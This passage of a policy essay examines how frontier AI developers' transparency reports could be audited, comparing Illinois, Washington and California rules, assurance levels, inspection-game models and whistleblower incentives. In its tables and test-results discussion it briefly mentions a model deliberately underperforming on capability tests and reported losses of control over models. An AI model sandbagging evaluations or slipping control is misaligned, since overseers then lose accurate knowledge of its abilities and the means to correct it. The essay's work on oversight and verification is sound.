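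The auditor is entitled to see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can forbid copying and note-taking. The act doesn't mention staff interviews or tests of the model, so a careful auditor would want both in the contract.

The report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer itself decides what to redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe what kind of material it removed and why.

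DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. Legislators did foresee that the state might obtain a copy, because they exempted such copies from public records requests, and the attorney general could probably get one in a lawsuit. But the state would need grounds to sue, and the best grounds might be in the redacted passages. The act doesn't require the auditor to tell the state anything directly.

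A developer that skips its first audit risks a penalty of at most $1 million, which may well be less than a thorough audit costs.

### Licensed auditors in Washington, voluntary audits in California

The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to have a yearly compliance audit and publish a redacted report, much as in Illinois. Very large developers would also need a licensed independent verification organization (IVO), which could see unredacted records at any time, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours.

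The government could refuse or withdraw a licence, which gives it some of the control that the researchers had in Gujarat. But developers would still hire their own IVOs. The bill's sponsors seem to see this danger, since the bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on how independent IVOs are from the AI industry.

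The IVO's main task also differs from checking figures, since it would assess whether a developer's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest IVOs could read the same records and disagree about that because one values medical research more highly or thinks a pandemic less likely. An IVO could spend most of its time on this question and very little on checking the test results it relies on.

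If the bill became law before 2028, it would probably displace the Illinois audit before anyone had carried one out.

California dropped an audit clause from SB 53 in 2025. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the clause would have required large developers to retain an auditor every year, give the auditor any reasonably necessary material, and let the results go to the attorney general. The committee lists other bills that lost their audit clauses, including one on companion chatbots and one on bias in health care.

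California now regulates AI auditors but doesn't require frontier developers to hire one. Governor Newsom signed two laws on September 9, 2026 (Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026)). The first (GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026)) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to write criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs), which may charge the companies they assess market rates. Developers' main incentive to use an IVO is that a company sued over harm from its AI can offer an audit as relevant evidence, though not conclusive proof, that it behaved well.

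The second law requires a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and bars anyone who isn't on it from auditing compliance with state law. The official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that legislators softened the rules on independence. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit. The law also forbids audit firms to retaliate against employees who blow the whistle, and anyone can report a registered auditor's misconduct to the agency.

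### Six million missing chip-hours

Suppose an auditor visits the company that ran 30 days of reinforcement learning and reported 20. Its 25,000 chips were available for 120 days, or 72 million chip-hours. The company reported 90 days of pretraining and 20 of reinforcement learning, which account for 66 million. The auditor asks what the company used the other 6 million for.

The company might answer that the chips were idle. An H100 draws up to 700 watts under heavy load, so 25,000 of them use as much as 4,200 megawatt-hours in ten days, and far less when idle. The electricity bill would show the difference. The power company issues that bill and has no reason to help the company lie, so the bill is a check much like the wage figure that a Danish employer sends to the tax authority.

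The company might answer instead that the chips were running another experiment, which the electricity bill can't disprove. The auditor would then check the cluster's job records and the checkpoints, the copies of the model that engineers save during training. A checkpoint from the 25th day of reinforcement learning is hard to explain if training stopped on the 20th.

The faulty dashboard needs a different check, because there the chip-hours are right and the utilisation is wrong. A common rule of thumb gives the operations used in pretraining:

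operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the words and pieces of words that the model reads. Suppose the model has 500 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token. The dashboard's utilisation of 0.40 implies 7.7 × 10^25 operations over 90 days of pretraining, or about 25.7 trillion tokens. If the training data records show that the model read 27.6 trillion tokens, the true figure is 8.3 × 10^25 operations, and utilisation was 0.43. An auditor can find this mistake by comparing the two token counts, without suspecting anyone of wrongdoing.

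Other reported items are less tidy:

| Item | What an auditor can compare | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Job records, checkpoints, token counts, electricity and cloud bills | Whether to count an older model's work on the training text |
| Test results | Raw answers, the full list of test runs, a rerun on the same version of the model | Whether the test was hard enough, and whether the model was doing its best |
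| Incidents | Monitoring alerts, access records, staff messages | Whether an event was a loss of control, and how serious it was |
| Compliance with the framework | Dates, minutes and approvals of required reviews | What a vague promise required |

A false biology result would be fairly easy to catch, since the model's raw answers would contradict the published score. The full list of test runs would also expose selective reporting, such as running a test five times and publishing the most reassuring run.

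An auditor could have compared OpenAI's count of more than 80 losses of control with the company's monitoring alerts, which California's attorney general has not been able to do. But an auditor can't count incidents that nobody recorded. If a company's monitoring misses attacks like the one on Hugging Face, an auditor could at most say that the company's records are too poor to support any total, which would still be useful to know.

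A dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex would have given an auditor the most trouble. The auditor could easily have established which safeguards OpenAI had applied, but would then have had to decide whether an ambiguous sentence in the framework required more. An auditor whom OpenAI could replace the next year would have had a reason to accept OpenAI's reading.

### How sure can an auditor be?

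*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that every audit state how much confidence it deserves, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, which the paper calls the peak of current practice, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, take less on trust and examine the company as a whole. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

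Only at AAL-4 could auditors rule out material deception by the company, and neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. This is a large concession from supporters of audits, many of whom work for organisations that evaluate AI. These limits suggest that the audits developers can buy in 2028 will catch honest mistakes, omissions and clumsy lies, but may miss well-forged records.

Forging records is harder than writing down a wrong total, though, because the job records, checkpoints and cloud bills would all have to agree, and more people would have to help. If each person involved has a 5% chance of exposing the lie, the invented figure used earlier, the chance of exposure rises from 14% with three people to 54% with 15. An audit can therefore make lying riskier even if the auditor never detects the lie.

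Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial ties, to wait before moving to or from the industry, and to work on standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor. They propose an equivalent of the PCAOB to oversee AI auditors, and call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that don't depend on the company being audited.

Anthropic has suggested one in its policy proposal of June 2026, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes at length. The proposal includes government money or pooled funding for evaluators, much like the central fund in Gujarat. Evaluators would also publish their opinion of any redactions, which would partly fix the weakness in Illinois. But they would have to keep a model's size and cost confidential, so they might check a compute total but be unable to publish it. They could presumably still say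 that the developer's claim was false.

### Cost, secrecy and a shortage of auditors

Nobody has published a reliable price for a full audit of a frontier developer. If one cost $10 million, an assumed figure, Anthropic would earn that back in a little over an hour at its October revenue. For a company with $600 million in annual revenue, it would be a real burden, at 1.7% of that revenue. Brundage and colleagues accept that thorough audits will always cost something, and add that if only careful companies pay for them, careless ones gain an advantage. This supports making audits compulsory, but also keeping the simplest ones cheap, such as adding up chip-hours, which should cost far less than judging a whole safety programme.

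Secrecy is a more serious objection, because the records that prove a compute figure also show how the company trains its models, and any outsider who reads them could leak something. Financial auditors and security testers already handle secrets under strict contracts. AI auditors could work on site under similar contracts, or use software that analyses sensitive files and reveals only the result. Security rules can also make an audit worse, since an auditor barred from taking notes will struggle to reconcile records of 72 million chip-hours.

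Few firms could do these audits today. Latham & Watkins expects the Illinois rules to limit the choice of auditors considerably in the short term, because traditional auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. Many of the people who understand frontier training learned it at a frontier developer and may still own its shares. Ziosi and colleagues think California will have to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. An auditor with only five or six possible clients can't easily afford to lose one, which makes the conflict of interest worse. But the shortage of auditors may help if it keeps developers from switching to a more lenient one.

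Auditors also need standards to audit against. Illinois tells them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from accounting, where professional bodies have spent decades writing such standards. The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups called AI auditing "virtually non-existent" in a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes. They said the field lacked standard procedures and rules for auditors' conduct. Xinhua reports that the Business Software Alliance, another trade group, opposed California's two laws because they would create separate state standards while national and international ones were still developing. OpenAI supported both laws.

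The trade groups are right about the gap, although they have an interest in delay. The gap is widest where an auditor has to judge whether a safeguard is adequate. Checking a compute total is only bookkeeping once there is a clear definition of what to count.

There is little time for any of this. California's criteria for IVOs are due on January 1, 2028, the day the Illinois duty begins, and California's registry of auditors is due a year later. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers run a trial audit before then.

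## Can penalties and whistleblowers take the place of audits?

If good auditors are scarce, a legislature could instead fine developers that lie in their reports and protect the people who expose them, without requiring audits. California did roughly this in 2025 with SB 53. Its fines are too small to test the idea fairly, so the version worth considering has heavy fines and strong protections for insiders.

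There is a good case for replacing audits with penalties and whistleblowers, partly because auditing has limits. Before legislators dropped audits from SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wanted to give the "nascent industry" of AI auditing until 2030 to grow. Brundage and colleagues, who favor audits, concede that the two levels of audit now feasible are less likely to detect fraud than error. A basic audit typically takes a few weeks, whereas the engineer on the training cluster was present for all 30 days of reinforcement learning.

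Another argument against requiring audits now is that policymakers don't yet know enough to write good standards for them. Ziosi and colleagues explain that SB 53 relies on the companies because they hold much of the expertise, and because policymakers need evidence before they can write better rules. AEI likewise calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Audit standards written in 2026 could well be out of date by 2028.

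Cost is a weaker argument against audits. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and the next level $1 million or more. Even $1 million is under 0.2% of revenue for a developer that brings in $600 million a year.

Critics describe the same design as a gap. According to *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), enforcement in California will have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Whether that is enough depends partly on how often a regulator must check reports for the threat of penalties to deter false ones, which can be worked out with game theory.

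### The inspection game

Inspection games are models of an inspector with limited resources and someone who may be breaking a rule. Researchers have applied them to arms control, tax, fare evasion and pollution. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, use a simple version. With a developer and a regulator as the players, it looks like this:

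| | Regulator audits | Regulator doesn't audit |
|---|---|---|
| Company lies | Company gets G − F, regulator gets R − K | Company gets G, regulator gets 0 |
| Company tells the truth | Company gets 0, regulator gets −K | Both get 0 |

G is the gain from the lie, F the penalty, K the cost of an audit and R what catching a lie is worth to the regulator. If F is larger than G and R is larger than K, neither player can settle on one choice. A company that expects an audit tells the truth, a regulator that expects the truth saves its money, and then the company lies again. The only stable outcome is for both to randomise:

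probability of an audit = G / F

probability of a lie = K / R

Suppose a lie is worth $50 million to a company, the penalty is $365 million, an audit costs $1 million and the regulator values catching a liar at $5 million. In the game between them, the regulator audits 14% of the time and the company lies 20% of the time. If the penalty rises to $600 million, the regulator audits only 8% of the time and the company still lies 20% of the time, because its rate of lying depends only on the cost of an audit and the value the regulator places on catching a liar. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which applies a similar game to training AI systems, calls this the "paradox of penalties".

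People don't behave quite as the theory predicts. Rauhut and Junker had 196 participants play the game in a laboratory, where half could steal 5 points from each other and the other half could pay to inspect them. The fine for a thief was 6 points in some rounds and 25 in others. The theory predicted that the higher fine would cut inspections from 83% to 20% and leave theft at 50%, but it reduced both inspections and theft. So higher fines probably do deter lies, but they also tempt inspectors to check less often.

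The game partly supports the case against audits, since a 14% chance of inspection is enough to deter lying without inspecting everyone. But the chance can't be zero, and it deters lying only if the penalty is larger than the gain, which isn't true of SB 53's penalty for this lie.

A statute can also stop the regulator from relaxing its checks. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) uses the term "leader" for an inspector who announces a strategy and is bound by it. Illinois's yearly audit is a commitment of this kind, since it is required even in years when the companies seem honest.

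### Which reports are worth checking?

An inspector with little money should also choose its targets well. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, imagined a firm that raises money for a project and alone sees how much the project earns. The investor can learn the amount only by paying for an audit. Townsend showed that the best fixed rule is to audit when the firm says it earned too little to pay what it promised. A firm that pays in full doesn't need to be audited, because it gains nothing by pretending to have had a good year. He also showed that random audits can do better than any fixed rule.

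For AI, a regulator should focus its checks on reports that reduce a company's obligations. A company is unlikely to inflate its compute total to 1.3 × 10^26, since that would mean more paperwork, so the regulator can mostly leave that report alone. It should visit a company that reports 9.4 × 10^25, just under the threshold, or claims that its model can't help anyone make a biological weapon.

SB 53 doesn't require developers to report compute totals, so there is no report of the figure that most needs checking. Requiring a total from every developer above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations would fix this. Townsend's rule would still miss a company that used 2 × 10^26 operations and reported 1.2 × 10^26, because the reported total is also above SB 53's threshold of 10^26, where a company would rather not be.

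### Adding the checks together

Let w be the probability that an insider exposes a lie and a the probability that an audit does. If the two are independent, the lie survives only if both fail, so

probability of exposure = 1 − (1 − w)(1 − a)

A reasonable value for w is 5%, in line with the rough estimate that employees expose 4% to 6% of corporate frauds. For a, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and recognises a faulty one 80% of the time, so the chance of catching any particular fault is 8/20 × 0.8, or 32%. The same calculation applies to 20 claims in a transparency report, as long as the company can't predict which 8 the auditor will pick.

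Exposure isn't yet punishment. Suppose the state sues over half of the lies it learns about and wins 60% of those cases. (Both figures are invented.) The company then pays for 30% of exposed lies. For the lie worth $50 million, the expected penalties are:

| Checks | Chance of exposure | Chance of paying | Penalty of $1 million | Penalty of $365 million | Penalty of $600 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
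| Insiders only | 5% | 1.5% | $15,000 | $5.5 million | $9 million |
| Insiders and a gullible auditor (a = 10%) | 14.5% | 4.4% | $44,000 | $16 million | $26 million |
| Insiders and a competent auditor (a = 32%) | 35% | 11% | $106,000 | $39 million | $64 million |
| Insiders and an auditor who checks all 20 claims (a = 80%) | 81% | 24% | $243,000 | $89 million | $146 million |

Only three of the twelve amounts are above $50 million, and all three require both a competent auditor and a penalty in the hundreds of millions. Insiders alone don't deter this lie at any of the penalties. Under SB 53, audits alone don't deter it either, because even if every lie came to light and every case succeeded, the company would pay $1 million and keep $49 million.

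Insiders can do much better than 5% when many of them know about the lie. If a whole safety team saw the model's real biology results and w is 50%, the expected penalty from a $365 million fine is about $55 million, which is enough to deter the lie without an auditor. For lies like that, heavy fines and good whistleblower protection might replace an audit.

The formula's weak point is that it treats whistleblowers and audits as independent checks. A lie that only three people know about is hard for insiders to expose and probably hard for an auditor to find, so the two checks tend to fail together. On the other hand, an auditor who interviews staff gives a nervous engineer someone to talk to, which should raise w. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have gone further by barring developers from using contracts to silence the outside firms that help them assess catastrophic risk, but the final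 law has no such protection.

An auditor who finds the false result before release can also stop the company from earning the $50 million, so a penalty doesn't have to offset that gain later. A yearly audit will usually come too late to do this.

### Lies and honest mistakes

Penalties for lying and protections for whistleblowers both depend on someone knowing the truth. At the company with the faulty dashboard, nobody knows the dashboard is wrong, so the threat of a penalty wouldn't prevent the error and no employee could report it.

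Penalties can indirectly reduce such mistakes to some extent, because California and the EU can punish careless ones. But a careful company can still report a wrong number. A court would rightly not penalize it, and the error would stay in the record.

An auditor can correct a wrong number in a report without proving intent or fining anyone. Mistakes also tend to persist, which gives the auditor several chances to catch them. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the chance of catching a fault is 32% in one yearly audit and 69% over three. Three years is too long for models that last a few months, so an auditor should check the compute total in every audit, not only when it happens to be sampled.

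Whether penalties can replace audits depends on what the state wants from the figures. If it only wants to discourage lying, heavy fines and few audits may be enough. But California also wants its Department of Technology to advise on how to define a frontier model. If developers' compute totals are 8% too low, that advice will be inaccurate even if nobody lied.

### Which check suits which report

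| Reported item | What insiders and fear of a penalty can catch | What they are likely to miss | Best main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | A hidden training run, if enough staff worked on it | Wrong utilisation, disputed definitions, a lie known to three people | Audit of job records and token counts |
| Test results | A false score that a whole team saw | A badly built test, or a model that underperformed in it | Outside rerun, with insiders as a backstop |
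| Compliance with the framework | A review that never took place | A vague promise that nobody can clearly break | Insiders for skipped steps, a yearly audit for the rest |
| Incidents | An incident that staff discussed and the company didn't report | An incident that no monitor recorded | Insiders and penalties, plus an audit of the monitoring |
| Internal use | Heavy use of a model the company called restricted | Anything staff can't compare with the confidential summary | Audit of access logs, with insiders for undisclosed models |

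Compute is the clearest case for audits, with the large exception of undisclosed clusters. An auditor can add up the hours on a known cluster but can't easily prove that the company has no others. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at the lower levels to take claims about compute use largely on trust, and say that neither of the two feasible levels can detect undisclosed training runs. The people who built an undisclosed cluster would know about it, so a whistleblower could report one that auditors can't detect.

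The case for doing without auditors is strongest for incidents, at least at first. An audit months later is no help in an emergency. Staff and victims can report an incident sooner, and a real penalty for silence pushes the company to disclose it promptly. The auditor's job is to check whether the company's monitoring would detect an incident at all.

Penalties and whistleblowers can therefore replace an audit when many people know the truth and the penalty is larger than the gain from lying. Usually only a few people know the true compute totals, and the penalties under SB 53 are smaller than the gain from a valuable lie of any kind.

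### Cheaper than a full audit

Several designs fall between trusting the company and auditing everything.

Random audits are the obvious option. Brundage and colleagues include regular unannounced inspections in their highest level of assurance, which is not yet feasible, but an unannounced visit by itself needs no new technology. Choosing companies at random makes little sense when there are only a handful. If each had a 14% chance of a visit each year, it would get one about every seven years. It makes more sense to choose at random which claims to check and when to visit.

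von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, works out the odds for dates. Say an inspector has one visit to spend on four quarterly summaries of internal-use risk, and a company caught lying loses seven times what it hoped to gain. By his formula, the inspector should come in the first quarter with a probability of 9%, in the second with 10% and in the third with 11% if the visit hasn't happened yet, and otherwise in the fourth for certain. The company then has no reason to lie as long as the visit is still to come. Once the inspector has been, it can lie safely until the end of the year.

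That loophole exists because von Stengel's inspector can only catch what is happening during the visit. Good records close it, since an auditor in December can read the logs from March. SB 53 requires companies to keep unredacted documents for five years, but that rule doesn't mention training logs or raw test answers. Brundage and colleagues propose tamper-evident logs, which show whether anyone has altered them, but only at their highest level. A company could already do a simpler version by sending the state a quarterly hash of its logs, a short code that would change if anyone edited the files. The hash reveals nothing about how the company trains its models, but it also can't show that the logs were true to begin with, and it is useless if no one ever opens the logs.

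The state could also count missing records against the company. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) models one party that proposes actions and another that may audit the reasons given. It finds that occasional checks can be enough if the second party also rejects whatever it can't verify. A regulator could likewise treat any model as trained with more than 10^26 operations until its developer produces the logs. This would be harsh on a small company with messy records, though it would soon lead the company to keep better ones.

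Another idea is to require a named executive to sign a company's reports. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have required a yearly statement of compliance signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. An earlier draft exposed the signer to a perjury charge, but legislators removed that provision in August 2024. Signatures work in securities law partly because an accounting firm checks the accounts behind them. Without an audit, an executive can honestly sign whatever the staff provide. A signature does at least identify whom to question later, and a cautious executive may order an internal check before signing.

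Lower penalties for companies that correct themselves, as Kaplow and Shavell proposed in 1994, would save the state money because it wouldn't need to investigate those that confess. SB 53 takes a small step in this direction. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it lets a developer that learns more about an incident file an amended report. The trade groups' request for 60 days to fix any violation could instead discourage early correction. If the 60 days began only when the state complained, a developer that lied could wait to be caught and then correct the report without penalty.

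The discount for confessing also depends on the checks it is supposed to replace, because a company gains by confessing only if the reduced fine is less than the expected penalty for lying. With insiders as the only check and SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million, a lie has an expected penalty of $15,000, so the fine for confessing would have to be lower than that. With a competent auditor and a $365 million penalty, the state could fine a company that confessed almost $39 million, and confessing would still be better for the company than lying.

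The last design is to pay whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues suggest bounties for people who reveal unaccounted computing power, which suits the hidden cluster well. The bounty would have to be large, because an engineer may be risking $1.2 million in unvested stock. A share of SB 53's penalty couldn't fund a bounty that size, so the money would have to come from a public fund, an industry levy or much higher fines. Bounties could also bring in tips from people who have misread a log, and the state would need technical staff to sort them.

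Money may not be the main obstacle to whistleblowing. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations* reports preliminary survey results in which very few current insiders trust the government to act on a report quickly and knowledgeably. One said that even asking about the company's own procedures felt uncomfortable. The group recommends requiring companies to prove that their training works, for example by showing that 90% of a random sample of staff can answer 80% of the questions on where and how to report. A state could require this next year, because doing so needs neither auditors nor larger fines.
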